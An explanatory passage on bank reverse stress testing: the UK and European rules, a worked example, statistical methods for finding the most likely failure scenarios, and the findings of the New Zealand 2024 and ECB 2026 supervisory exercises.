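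The FSA announced the final rule in December 2009 and gave firms twelve months to comply (Langton, 2009, *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that took over bank supervision in 2013, still publishes the text of the rule, known as SYSC 20. According to the PRA's *Reverse stress testing*, a firm had to "test its business plan to failure". It had to identify circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they were. If the risk of failure was unacceptably high by the firm's own standard, the firm had to act to prevent or reduce it. Senior management or the board had to approve the results at least once a year.

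International supervisors had meanwhile taken up the idea. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), published that May, said that a bank's testing programme should include reverse stress tests to "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks". These tests could start from insolvency, a lack of cash or a breach of the capital rules. The committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced this document with more general guidance. The current version, *Stress testing* (2026), lists the same starting points but says only that reverse tests "can be useful in helping banks to identify their core vulnerabilities".

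The European Banking Authority is firmer in its 2018 *Guidelines on institutions' stress testing*. It asks banks to run reverse stress tests regularly, assess how likely the scenarios are and address the weaknesses they find.

In Britain the wording has hardly changed since 2009. The binding rule for banks, now the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing*, dates from August 2015 and repeats the main provisions of SYSC 20. The accompanying guidance is slightly softer: the FSA said that a firm "should" consider scenarios in which the failure of a major counterparty brings it down, while the PRA's latest guidance (2026) uses "could". In January 2026, the PRA's *The Strong and Simple Framework* (2026) also gave small domestic banks more time. Under the PRA's *The ICAAP and the SREP for SDDTs*, they now update their full capital assessment, which includes the reverse test, at least every two years, or every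 year if they are new and growing.

### What counts as failure?

The British rules place a bank's failure point before the day its capital runs out, at "the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm" and the firm can no longer do business as a result. This may happen when most of its counterparties refuse to trade with it, or when its shareholders refuse to put in more money.

The FSA held workshops for firms in 2010 and published its answers to their questions as the FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011). It told firms to decide for themselves what failure would mean and suggested three places to start:

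- a cause, for example that investors notice the firm has lent too much to a risky sector;
- a consequence, for example that counterparties stop dealing with the firm or demand ruinous terms;
- an impact, for example that the firm can't win new business and its income dries up.

In a real failure these come in order, but a test designer can start with any of them and fill in the rest. The FSA also accepted slow routes to failure, such as a firm taking so little risk that it loses its customers to competitors and no longer earns enough.

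A set fall in the capital ratio is easier to work with than a loss of confidence, because every bank can calculate it and supervisors can compare the answers. The European Central Bank used a fall of 300 basis points in its 2026 exercise. However, this measure can miss a bank that runs out of cash while its capital ratio is still healthy. Loss of confidence is closer to how banks fail, but nobody has a formula for it, so the PRA may ask a bank to estimate how low its financial resources would have to fall, in a given scenario, before it failed.

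### Working backwards from a loss of €3 billion

The example bank from the previous section has €14 billion of CET1 capital, €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, €140 billion of loans and €20 billion of government bonds. Suppose it also has €120 billion of deposits. If the failure point is a fall of 300 basis points in its CET1 ratio, from 14% to 11%, the bank has to identify scenarios in which it would lose €3 billion.

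It begins by listing its vulnerabilities. The Basel Committee suggested looking at business lines where the bank's models show unusually good returns for the risk, at new products that have never been through a crisis, and at assets that are hard to sell. This is sensible advice, because a bank's models are least reliable in these places. Suppose the staff find two concerns. One is that €12 billion of the business loans went to suppliers of the car industry. The other is that the bank bought its bonds when interest rates were low and records them at their purchase price, so a fall in their value affects its capital only if it sells them. (In the previous section, such losses counted at once.)

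The staff then write a causal story for each. In the car scenario, a trade dispute closes the carmakers' main export market. They cancel orders, suppliers default, and workers who lose their jobs fall behind on their credit cards and mortgages. In the deposit scenario, interest rates rise by 3 percentage points, which lowers the market value of the bonds to €17 billion. The bank's payment system then fails, and alarmed customers begin to withdraw their money.

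The car scenario lasts a year, during which the bank earns €2.1 billion, so its loan losses have to reach €5.1 billion for it to fail. Suppose the bank recovers half of each defaulted supplier loan and loses €2.4 billion on its other lending. If a quarter of the supplier loans default, the bank loses another €1.5 billion, and its capital falls by only €1.8 billion after income. The staff therefore raise the default rate until the bank reaches the failure point, at 45%.

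The deposit scenario lasts only a few weeks, so income offsets little of the loss. To pay out €12 billion, the bank sells bonds that cost it €14.1 billion and loses €2.1 billion. The staff then raise the assumed withdrawals until the loss reaches €3 billion.

| | Car scenario | Deposit scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Time to failure | One year | A few weeks |
| First attempt | 25% of supplier loans default; the ratio falls by 180 basis points | Customers withdraw €12 billion; the ratio falls by 210 basis points |
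| Severity needed for 300 basis points | 45% of supplier loans default | Customers withdraw €17 billion, about 14% of deposits |
| Source of the loss | Bad loans, partly offset by income | Bonds sold for less than they cost |
| Hidden assumption | The suppliers will not all get into trouble together | The bank will never have to sell its bonds |

When the ratio reaches 11% in the deposit scenario, the bank has just sold its last bond. It still has far more capital than the rules require, but it has no cash left for further withdrawals. If interest rates had risen by only 2 percentage points, the bonds would have raised €18 billion, and the bank would have run out of cash after losing €2 billion. Its business plan would have failed by the British definition, but a test that defined failure only as a 300-basis-point fall in the ratio would have excluded the scenario.

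The bank then considers management actions, the steps it says it would take to limit the damage. The FSA wanted scenarios in which the firm fails even after taking every action available to it. In the car scenario, the bank might plan to sell €10 billion of mortgages. If buyers pay the full amount, the sale removes €5 billion of risk-weighted assets and lifts the ratio from 11% to 11.6%, and the default rate has to rise to 54% before the bank fails. But buyers may want a discount in a slump. If they pay 5% less, the bank loses €0.5 billion on the sale and the ratio rises only to 11.05%.

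To do this calculation, the staff have to assume a price for the mortgages, and the plan had left that assumption out. They still have to check the price, for instance by asking likely buyers. In the deposit scenario, the bank might plan to borrow from the central bank against its mortgages. It could test this by preparing some of the loans as collateral and borrowing a small sum.

The staff also have to judge whether the scenarios are plausible. They can check how many of the suppliers sell to the same few carmakers, and how many of the deposits belong to large customers whose balances exceed the deposit guarantee limit.

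The last step is to decide what to change. The PRA expects a bank to allow for the time it would have to react. In the car scenario, the bank has months to cut new lending or raise capital. In the deposit scenario, protection has to be in place beforehand, so the bank might arrange its central bank borrowing now or replace some of its bonds with ones that lose less when rates rise.

### What changes when the failure comes first?

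A bank can pass an ordinary stress test without learning what could hurt it, as Charles Schwab did in 2026. In a reverse stress test, if the bank survives a scenario, its staff have to make the scenario worse or look for a different one, until they find one that it would not survive. The FSA was also interested in scenarios that a firm survived if they revealed serious problems, but these did not count towards the requirement.

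Banks also can't make a reverse test milder by choosing a smaller shock, because the failure point fixes the size of the loss. The Basel Committee found that before the crisis, the scenarios banks called severe typically cost them no more than a quarter's earnings. At many banks, risk managers had trouble persuading senior management to accept anything harsher, and boards often regarded extreme scenarios as implausible. A manager can still dismiss the scenario a reverse test produces as far-fetched. According to the committee, most senior managers did so before 2008 because they thought such events too remote to be worth analysing. But to dismiss the car scenario, a manager has to explain why 45% of the suppliers could not default, and a colleague who knows the industry can disagree.

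Reverse stress tests also produce scenarios that fit the bank better. A supervisor's recession scenario is the same for every bank, and the three to five scenarios that Schuermann recommends would be too. The Basel Committee gave the example of a bank with large holdings of complex securities backed by loans. Before the crisis, such a bank could have asked what would cause losses as large as those that later occurred, then checked whether its hedges would work when nobody was buying and the firms that had sold it protection were in trouble themselves. But the committee wrote this in 2009, when it knew which securities had failed, and a bank in 2006 might have examined different risks. The committee also reported that some banks had found concentrations of risk with this kind of test, but gave no details.

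### What do the rules leave to the bank?

The bank itself judges which scenarios are plausible. The FSA let firms rank their scenarios by likelihood instead of asking for probabilities. It is easier to judge which route a failed firm most likely took than to estimate how likely the failure was to begin with. The Basel Committee had also just warned that estimated probabilities of extreme events tend to be unreliable. But the rule requires action only if the risk of failure is unacceptably high, and a ranking can't show whether it is, because the top scenario might have a chance of one in twenty or one in ten thousand.

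The FSA wanted firms to document how they selected scenarios, but it did not require them to record the ones they had dismissed as too unlikely. This is a weakness in the method. If a bank wrongly believes that its depositors would never leave, it will drop the scenario in which they do, and the supervisor may never learn that anyone had thought of it.

The number of routes is also open. An ordinary stress test turns one scenario into one loss, but many scenarios can produce the same loss. Let *m*, *b*, *p* and *c* be the example bank's loss rates on mortgages, business loans, commercial property loans and credit cards. With loans in billions of euros, the bank reaches the failure point within a year whenever

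80*m* + 40*b* + 10*p* + 10*c* = 5.1

Losses of 12.75% on business loans alone would be enough, and so would losses of about 6.4% on mortgages alone. Endless combinations of smaller losses on both would also be enough, and the equation leaves out bond sales, fraud and fines. The FSA asked firms to start with a wide range of scenarios and narrow it to the most threatening ones. It expected larger firms to submit more scenarios but never set a number. A bank that stops after two plausible scenarios has met the requirement, though a third that nobody thought of may be more likely.

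What a bank has to fix after a reverse stress test depends largely on its risk appetite, the amount of risk its board is willing to accept. However, the PRA considers the weaknesses that reverse tests reveal when it reviews a bank, and it will require the bank to reduce the risk of failure if necessary. When a firm's test was poor, the FSA planned to give it feedback and a second chance.

### Why do reverse tests rarely affect capital requirements?

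Reverse stress tests overlap with recovery plans, in which banks set out what they could do to restore their capital or funding in a crisis. A recovery plan is useful while those actions can still save the bank, whereas a reverse test makes the scenario worse until they no longer can. If the example bank could borrow €12 billion against its mortgages, its recovery plan might describe how it would survive withdrawals of €25 billion. A reverse test would need withdrawals of more than €29 billion, enough to exhaust both the bonds and the borrowing. The PRA lets banks use reverse tests as a starting point for their recovery scenarios, and the European guidelines recommend doing so for scenarios that bring a bank close to default.

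Neither exercise is mainly about how much capital a bank should hold. *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime* (Hamilton, 2010) describes the reverse test as a tool for business planning and risk management. The FSA wanted to know what firms themselves thought could go wrong. It promised not to turn the results directly into capital requirements, but warned that a firm might still face a higher requirement if the exercise exposed poor oversight.

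The design of the test supports this choice. American supervisors can base a requirement on the fall in the capital ratio because their test measures it. A reverse test starts with a fall chosen in advance, so the size of that fall gives no information about the bank. The test instead shows how bad events have to get before the bank fails, which is hard to compare when one bank describes a slump in the car industry and another a run on its deposits. More capital may also be the wrong remedy. If the example bank replaced €3 billion of borrowed money with capital, it would end the deposit scenario with a ratio of 14% but still have no bonds left to sell. And if supervisors required extra capital for every likely route to failure that banks described, banks would have a reason to describe only unlikely ones.

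The results can still affect capital indirectly. The PRA expects banks to consider them when choosing scenarios for their ordinary stress tests, which help determine how much capital the banks need.

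## Can failure scenarios be found by calculation instead of imagination?

The staff of the example bank thought of a slump in the car industry and a run on deposits, then made each one worse until the bank failed. Another team might have thought of other scenarios, and neither could have shown that it had found the most likely one. Mathematicians and economists have tried to replace this search with a calculation. They list the variables that drive a bank's losses, estimate from past data how these variables move together, and compute the most likely combination that would cause a given loss. The calculation finds surprising combinations of the listed variables, and some of these researchers say it finds dangers that experts miss. It can't find a danger that depends on a variable missing from the list.

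### The most likely way to lose a given amount

Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, state the problem in its usual form, which is to find the most likely scenario x among those that cause a loss of at least ℓ. The scenario x lists how far each risk factor moves, and the risk factors are the variables that drive the loss, such as unemployment or exchange rates. Engineers who study how structures fail solve the same problem and call the answer the design point.

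The answer is exact if the loss is a weighted sum of the factors, w·x, and the factors x, measured from their expected values, follow a normal distribution. Each weight in w is the loss caused by a one-unit move in the corresponding factor. The factors' covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each factor and the covariance of each pair.

Under a normal distribution, the likelihood of a scenario depends only on xᵀΣ⁻¹x, the square of its distance from the expected outcome. This distance is measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlation between factors. If two factors usually rise together, a scenario in which both rise is closer to the expected outcome than one in which they move in opposite directions.

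The most likely scenario is therefore the closest one that costs at least ℓ. It costs exactly ℓ, because any scenario that costs more becomes likelier if all its moves shrink a little. At the closest point, no small change that keeps the loss at ℓ can reduce the distance any further. This requires Σ⁻¹x to be a multiple of w, so x = kΣw for some number k. Setting w·x equal to ℓ gives k = ℓ/(wᵀΣw), and the solution is

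x* = ℓΣw / (wᵀΣw), at a distance of ℓ / √(wᵀΣw).

Since wᵀΣw is the variance of the loss, the distance is ℓ measured in standard deviations of the loss. Each entry of Σw is one factor's covariance with the loss, so a factor's move in the solution depends on that covariance, even if the factor causes none of the loss.

Suppose a small bank loses €3 million for every standard deviation by which unemployment exceeds the forecast, and €2 million for every standard deviation by which property prices fall short of it. The bank fails if it loses €10 million, so w = (3, 2) and ℓ = 10. If the correlation between the two factors is 0.5, then

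Σw = (3 + 0.5 × 2, 0.5 × 3 + 2) = (4, 3.5)

wᵀΣw = 3 × 4 + 2 × 3.5 = 19

x* = 10 × (4, 3.5) / 19 = (2.1, 1.8).

In the most likely failure, unemployment is 2.1 standard deviations worse than forecast and property prices are 1.8 worse. The distance is 10/√19, or 2.3, and a normally distributed loss is at least that far above its average about 1.1% of the time. This is the chance of losing €10 million or more in any scenario, not the chance of this particular one. The calculation reverses value-at-risk by starting with the loss and finding its probability.

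| Correlation | Unemployment, standard deviations | Property prices, standard deviations | Distance | Chance of losing €10 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.05 | 2.0% |

The scenario hardly changes from row to row, but failure is about seven times as likely in the last row as in the first. The bank can't estimate the correlation precisely. If ten years of quarterly data give a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.70, which puts the chance of failure between 0.6% and 1.5%. That range holds only if the correlation stays the same in a crisis, and in August 2007 correlations rose along with the losses. A bank can therefore make a scenario look implausible by estimating the correlation from a calm period.

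The shape of the distribution matters even more when the failure point is far away. If the bank failed only after losing €20 million, the chance of failure would be about 1 in 450,000 under the normal distribution. It would be about 1 in 1,000 with the same standard deviations and correlation but tails as fat as Glasserman and colleagues estimated for weekly returns on a portfolio of world share indices. The most likely failure scenario is the same in both cases.

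A bank can also easily read too much into a single solution. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, suggest collecting all the failure scenarios that are nearly as likely as the most likely one. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a slump concentrated in jobs (2.5, 1.2) and one concentrated in property (1.7, 2.4) would both cost about €10 million. Each is about 60% as likely as the solution, and the bank would prepare for them quite differently.

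### Without the bell curve

Glasserman and colleagues wanted a method that didn't assume a normal distribution for extreme events. They average the factor moves from past periods in which the portfolio lost at least ℓ. If tails are fat, this average lies beyond the most likely scenario because it includes some losses far larger than ℓ, so they scale it back, multiplying by 0.8 for the share indices. They then vary the weight given to each past period to see how far the average can move before the weights become too uneven to be credible. This technique, called empirical likelihood, gives a region of plausible answers around the estimate.

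The method needs past losses at least as large as ℓ, and preferably many of them. In a simulation with five factors and ten bad periods, regions that should have contained the true scenario 95% of the time did so only 25% to 31% of the time. With fifty bad periods, the figure was 84% to 89%. When Glasserman and colleagues applied the method to six variables from the Federal Reserve's 2012 scenario, they had to use milder shocks for three because the originals went too far beyond the data.

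Their most interesting result concerns a portfolio held half in British pounds and the rest in equal parts of Australian dollars, euros, yen and Swiss francs. They looked for the most likely scenario behind a loss as bad as the worst 5% of months between 2000 and 2011. In that scenario the pound falls by 4.4% against the US dollar and the Australian dollar by 5.6%, but the yen rises by 1.0%, because the pound's largest falls tended to coincide with a stronger yen. Someone who built a bad scenario by making every holding fall would have missed this gain on the yen. However, the worst 5% of months are only about seven months, and the range of plausible values for the yen is wide.

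In *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (2025), Zhou and Nolde extend this estimator to cope with the shortage of extreme observations. Their earlier paper, *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024), addresses a different difficulty, that factors may be linked in different ways. A copula describes how factors move together, separately from how each one moves on its own. A vine copula builds this description from pairs of factors, so it can link two currencies closely in crashes and leave another pair almost unconnected. The result is a full model of the factors and the loss, so it can also be extended to losses larger than any in the data.

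A single scenario can mislead, as one of the real bank portfolios in that paper shows. The portfolio depended on five currencies. In most of the data from 2008 to 2020, it lost money when the Canadian and Australian exchange rates rose, but on a smaller group of days, mostly in the winter of 2015 to 2016 and the spring of 2020, it lost money when they fell. An average over all the bad days would mix the two patterns and could show hardly any movement. Zhou and Nolde therefore sort the days into two groups first and find a scenario for each. They attribute the two patterns to different market regimes, though a bank that had reversed its own positions might produce similar data.

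Another family of methods changes the whole probability model instead of looking for one scenario. In *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models*, Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal (2023) start with a model of ordinary conditions and choose a stress, such as a higher value-at-risk. They then find the smallest change to the model that produces this stress, using a standard measure of how far one distribution diverges from another. For the small bank, requiring an average loss of €10 million would move the centre of the distribution to the point found earlier, (2.1, 1.8), and leave the spread around it unchanged.

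Kroell and colleagues add a time dimension. In their example, an insurer's claims arrive at a constant average rate, with sizes drawn from a fixed distribution. Once they impose a stress on the total at the end of the period, both the rate and the size distribution depend on the date and the losses so far. The insurer can see how a bad year would build up and can ask how severe an early loss in one part of the business would have to be for the total to exceed its limit. Hurlin and colleagues object that such methods are less useful for identifying specific economic causes, which a board needs to know in order to act.

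Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, also work with changes over time, but they fix a fall in one asset class and compute the most likely moves in the others. The resulting scenario is consistent, but it starts with a cause rather than a failure. They first use a normal distribution, then empirical likelihood, and finally resample past days that resemble the stress. For the resampling, they convert the total fall into equal daily steps, so a 30% fall over 20 trading days becomes about 1.8% a day, and there are many past days like that. This assumes that a crash is a run of moderately bad days, with the same links between markets as on any other such day.

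### Loans, networks and simulated futures

The methods so far suit portfolios of traded assets, but a bank's loan losses are not a simple weighted sum, and supervisors judge a bank by its capital ratio. Hurlin and colleagues add the steps needed for loans to companies. Their scenario consists of a geopolitical risk index and several economic variables. For each industry, they specify how strongly these raise the probability that a borrower defaults and the share of the loan that the bank then loses. They use a model of joint defaults to calculate the loss for the whole portfolio. This loss reduces the bank's capital, while risk-weighted assets grow as borrowers weaken, and both lower the CET1 ratio. They then solve for the most likely scenario in which geopolitical risk rises and the ratio falls below a threshold.

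Hurlin and colleagues want to match the European Central Bank's failure point for 2026, a fall of 300 basis points, but their threshold formula mistakenly lowers the starting ratio by 3% of its value rather than by 3 percentage points. A bank that starts at 14% would count as failing at 13.58%, after losing 42 basis points, while the central bank's failure point would be 11%. The printed formula would therefore produce scenarios that are far too mild, and anyone using the method should correct it.

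Their plausibility score is the chance of a joint move at least as far from the expected outcome as the solution, in any direction. They recommend it for comparing different models, but it is only comparable between models with the same number of factors. The small bank's score is 7%. If the bank added eight factors unrelated to its losses or to the other factors, the score would rise to 87%, although the scenario and the 1.1% chance of failure would not change.

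Banks also pass losses on to one another, which a supervisor who tests them one at a time would miss. *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* (Grigat and Caccioli, 2017) looked for the smallest shocks that would make each of 44 large European banks lose a given share of its capital. In its model, a bank loses money on its outside assets, and its loans to other banks lose value as those banks weaken. If every bank passes on half of its loss in each round, an outside loss of 5% of capital eventually grows to 10%. If every bank passes on nine-tenths, an outside loss of 1% grows to the same 10%. If banks pass on more than they lose, the losses keep growing, and in the European network the smallest shocks that caused the given loss became concentrated in fewer banks.

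Grigat and Caccioli say that their method removes the arbitrary choice of a scenario and that the most dangerous scenarios are "automatically identified". But they measure a shock's size by adding up squared changes across banks, which treats the shocks to different banks as uncorrelated and equally variable, as in the first row of the table. Banks that hold similar assets would suffer together, so a shock that hits them all may be much more likely than its size suggests. They also had only each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks. They used an algorithm to spread these totals across the network, and it linked every bank to every other, unlike in real interbank networks.

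When the chain from events to losses is too complicated for a formula, a computer can generate many scenarios and keep the ones that end in failure. In *Systematic Scenario Selection*, Flood and Korenko (2015) proposed a sparse grid of well-spread shocks drawn from a plausible joint distribution. In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) simulated the euro area from the end of 2022, using a European Central Bank model of 19 economies and about 90 banks. In the model, weak banks cut their lending, which hurts the economy and, in turn, the banks.

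They selected the futures in which the combined CET1 ratio, which started at 15.2%, fell below 10%. The chance of this was 0.2% within one year, 2.8% within three and 9% within five. Over one year, the worst outcomes came from high inflation, rising interest rates and falling asset prices, while over three or five years they came from a recession. This difference supports Schuermann's case for running more than one scenario. In the simulations, a moderate slowdown did little harm, but beyond a certain point even a slightly worse economy reduced the capital ratio substantially.

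These methods all take the bank's exposures as known. *Designing Stress Scenarios* (2022), by Cecilia Parlatore and Thomas Philippon, studies a supervisor who doesn't know them and tries to learn them by asking banks to report their losses under hypothetical scenarios. If the supervisor didn't know the small bank's w and asked only about a scenario in which both factors worsen by one standard deviation, the bank would report a loss of €5 million, the same as a bank with weights of 1 and 4. Two scenarios that move one factor each would tell the banks apart. In Parlatore and Philippon's model, the best scenario for learning depends on what the supervisor already knows and what it could do with the answer, so it is not necessarily the most likely or most severe one. They find that the information is more valuable for interventions aimed at particular exposures than for general capital requirements.

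### What the calculation can't find

The case for calculation is strongest where people's habits distort the choice of scenario. In *Enhancing Financial Stability* (2024), a shorter account of their work, Aikman and colleagues describe how European authorities refine their official adverse scenario in several rounds, often making it milder because they want it to be comparable across countries. A computer search does not soften scenarios for this reason. It can also find combinations that look odd to an expert, such as the one with the rising yen, and show that a failure that seems remote would take only a small shock.

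Aikman and colleagues go further, writing that their simulations ensure that "no scenarios are missed" and that the approach avoids "human biases". But they draw the shocks from past ones, so the simulations recombine kinds of events that have already happened. The short-term danger they found closely resembled the inflation and rate rises that had followed the pandemic. People also chose which variables, banks and channels to include in the model, and assumed that banks can always borrow more in wholesale markets at a higher price. The simulations therefore never include a bank to which nobody will lend, however many are run.

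The small bank example shows how much such an omission can matter. Suppose the bank also loses money when customers withdraw deposits, because it has to sell bonds at a loss to repay them. Each standard deviation of extra withdrawals costs it €2 million, and withdrawals have a correlation of 0.6 with both unemployment and falling property prices.

| How the bank treats withdrawals | Most likely failure (unemployment, property, withdrawals) | Calculated chance of losing €10 million or more |
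|---|---|---|
| Leaves them off the list | 2.1, 1.8, no entry | 1.1% |
| Lists them but assumes that they cost nothing | 2.1, 1.8, 1.6 | 1.1% |
| Lists them at their true cost | 1.5, 1.3, 1.4 | 4.5% |

Failure is four times as likely as the bank believes, and milder events would cause it. If the bank lists withdrawals with a weight of zero, they still appear in the solution because they tend to rise when the bank is losing money. A reader might then ask how the bank would pay its customers, a question the result wouldn't raise if withdrawals were left off the list. More data on unemployment and property prices would make the figure of 1.1% more precise without bringing it closer to the true value.

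Better statistics don't solve this problem. Vine copulas describe the links between listed factors more accurately. The method of Kroell and colleagues makes unlikely events more likely, but it only considers models in which the same events are possible as in the original. Hurlin and colleagues include a term for losses other than bad loans, but they suggest that it can be set to zero when analyzing loans alone.

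Using market data directly avoids a formula but has a similar limit. Glasserman and colleagues re-examined a ranking of financial companies based on how far their shares fell on the stock market's worst days between June 2006 and June 2007. Bear Stearns came third and Lehman Brothers sixth, which is impressive given that both collapsed in 2008. But the insurer AIG came 100th, and the data placed nearly all of the top 50 above it with high statistical confidence. They acknowledge that share prices alone were not enough to measure AIG's importance. Those prices reflected little of the danger in its credit derivatives.

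The inputs to the calculation may be more useful than its answer for getting people to state and check their assumptions. To run the calculation for the example bank, somebody would have to estimate how closely the car suppliers' defaults are correlated, and a colleague could then dispute the estimate. But a model of loan losses has no input for the assumption that the bank will never have to sell its bonds, so the staff could complete the exercise without stating it.

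A bank can look for missing factors by checking which of its past losses the listed ones don't explain. If it lost €6 million in a quarter when unemployment and property prices were close to forecast, something else caused the loss. This check can only reveal factors that have already cost the bank money, so it would miss the risk of a forced bond sale at a bank that has never had to make one.

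## What did supervisors learn when they made many banks run reverse stress tests?

A bank can't easily tell which dangers it has overlooked, but a supervisor that collects reverse stress tests from many banks can compare the dangers they list. The British rule of 2009 made such comparisons difficult because each firm defined failure for itself. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand in 2024 and the European Central Bank (ECB) in 2026 each ran the exercise with many banks at once and published the findings.

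### New Zealand, 2024

The Reserve Bank usually gives banks a common scenario with a severe recession. For its 2024 solvency test, it instead asked them to work backwards from a capital outcome (Adams-Kane, 2024, *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing*). Each bank chose a scenario that suited its own business.

Most of the banks included a geopolitical event, and several concluded that a combination of events was the most likely way for them to breach their minimum capital requirements. But the large credit losses came from a few factors, chiefly unemployment and property prices, which also drive losses in an ordinary recession scenario. This may be because those are the main dangers to a mortgage lender, but it may also reflect the banks' models. A bank can start with a war or a blockade, but if its loss model uses unemployment and house prices as inputs, the staff have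 to express the event as changes in those inputs, and anything they can't express that way doesn't affect the estimated losses.

A less familiar finding is that banks are increasingly aware of the risks from changes or disruption in the insurance market, as Adams-Kane writes. A mortgage lender depends on its borrowers' insurance because the house secures the loan. If an earthquake destroys an uninsured house, the borrower still owes the money but the bank has little left to sell. A reverse stress test ought to reveal when a bank has assumed, without recognizing it, that every house will stay insured. However, some banks seem to have noticed the problem before, since Adams-Kane describes them as "increasingly aware" of it.

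Banks also drew attention to the link between solvency and liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash when people ask for it), and some modelled large increases in the cost of their funding. They told the Reserve Bank that the exercise had helped with risk identification, modelling, governance and recovery planning. This feedback is encouraging, but banks have little reason to criticise an exercise that their supervisor ordered.

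### The European exercise

The ECB's test was much larger, and the results are more detailed. ECB (2025) announced on 12 December 2025 that 110 of the banks it supervises would each have to identify geopolitical events that could lower their CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points. The banks also had to report how the scenario would affect their liquidity and how they would respond. They used their own models and methods, and filled in an extra questionnaire about their triggers, losses and remedies, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars' *The ECB will reverse stress-test banks on geopolitical risks in 2026*. To save work, this test replaced the reverse test that banks would otherwise have submitted with their yearly capital assessment.

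The ECB based its target on past losses. Over the past 15 to 20 years, the median fall in years when a banking sector in the EU lost capital was around 225 to 250 basis points, according to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). The ECB chose 300 as somewhat worse than that, and about a fifth of the banks set themselves a higher target. A loss of 300 basis points is serious, but it would leave the example bank with a ratio of 11%, far above its minimum. Unlike the British rule, which requires a bank to identify what would make it fail, the European exercise required only a severe loss, so a bank could complete it without considering the point at which its counterparties refuse to deal with it.

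The ECB also prohibited banks from assuming any government support beyond measures already approved, although they could assume that the central bank would change interest rates. Banks therefore had to calculate their losses without the kind of rescue that the banker at the British seminar had expected.

### Many routes to the same loss

The most common triggers in the banks' scenarios were military conflicts, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks, and a bank could combine up to five events. Many banks wrote about an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade conflict between China and the United States, or tensions around Taiwan. Some of the resulting slumps came with high inflation and others did not. Interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others, so by letting banks choose, the ECB covered both cases in one exercise,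 unlike the main American test.

The events caused losses in more ordinary ways. Bad loans were a frequent source, as in New Zealand, and so was lower interest income, especially where rates fell. Banks most often expected the losses to occur in commercial and retail banking.

The ECB then measured the severity of each bank's shocks against the historical record of each variable, such as GDP or house prices. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the same 300 basis points. This can mean that a bank has few risks, or that its models project little extra loss when conditions worsen.

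Suppose two banks both have the example bank's loans and income, so each reaches the failure point when it loses €5.1 billion, or 3.6% of its lending, in a year. In a normal year both lose 0.6%. In the first bank's model, each extra percentage point of unemployment adds half a point to the loss rate, so unemployment has to rise by about 6 points to reach the failure point. In the second bank's model it adds only a quarter of a point, so unemployment has to rise by 12 points and the bank looks twice as robust, even though its loans are identical to the first bank's.

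An ordinary stress test would hide this fault. In a scenario where unemployment rises by 6 points, the second bank would report a modest loss and seem well protected. A reverse test sets the loss in advance, so the same fault produces an absurdly severe scenario, and someone may ask why. The bank is implicitly assuming that borrowers will cope with a slump as well as its model predicts. A bank looking only at its own result could still take the severity as proof of its strength. The ECB could compare it with similar banks that needed much smaller shocks, but would still have to examine the loans to see which model was right.

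Supervisors could see other mistakes in a single bank's submission. A few banks projected smaller loan losses in a worsening economy. Some described an event in detail but then ran a simulation with no clear connection to the loans most exposed to it. The ECB also thought some banks were too optimistic about growth during the crisis. Most banks projected much slower growth than in their normal plans, but no widespread shrinking. A bank that projects growth in a downturn is counting on income from customers who still want loans and can repay them.

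These results don't show how likely a scenario is. The calculations in the previous section search for the most likely way to lose a given amount, but the ECB asked for the scenario most relevant and material to each bank, and said it need not be the most likely one. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could determine what insurance against losses from a geopolitical event should cost, and that no such market exists. A price would help a bank decide how much to spend on protection. It would be less useful for finding hidden assumptions, because traders can share those assumptions, as the case of AIG showed.

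### Depositors who stay calm

Supervisors judge a bank's liquidity partly by its liquidity coverage ratio, which divides the assets it can quickly turn into cash by the net outflows it would face in a 30-day stress. The minimum is 100%. The ECB found that the median ratio fell from 186% to 163% over a year in the banks' scenarios. The middle half of the banks ranged from 175% to 204% at the start and from 150% to 185% at the end.

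For the example bank, this would be a small disturbance. If its €20 billion of government bonds were its only liquid assets and gave it a ratio of 186%, its expected outflows would be €10.8 billion. If those stayed the same, a fall to 163% would mean losing about €2.5 billion of liquid assets, or 2% of its deposits, in the year when it lost more than a fifth of its capital. In the deposit scenario described earlier, customers withdrew 14% of deposits in a few weeks.

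The banks' new projections were mild compared with the results of the ECB's own 2019 liquidity stress test. Several banks projected no meaningful strain. Others projected little or no change in their foreign-currency position, where the ratios were lower to begin with and some banks fell below 100%. These banks were assuming that depositors and lenders would stay calm while the bank lost a large part of its capital.

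Banks could in some cases be right to assume that their liquidity would barely change, since a bank that still has a capital ratio of 11% or 12% after a trade war is solvent and its depositors may have no reason to leave. But a bank needs to justify that assumption, and entering almost the same liquidity figures before and after the crisis doesn't do so. The choice of failure point probably contributed to the problem, because banks had to adjust their scenarios until capital fell by 300 basis points but only had to report whatever happened to liquidity. A second exercise could instead tell each bank to assume that it runs out of cash and ask what would have to happen to its depositors.

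The reports on operational risks had a similar gap. Cyberattacks were listed as a possible disruption by 86 banks, 57 of which put them first, and 44 banks mentioned the failure of an outside service provider. Only 10 listed damage to physical assets, although military conflict was among the most common triggers, possibly because much of the fighting they imagined was far from their offices. These risks did not count towards the 300 basis points, so a bank could state that its payment system might fail without estimating the loss or checking whether the rest of its plan would still work.

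### Rescue plans that depend on other banks

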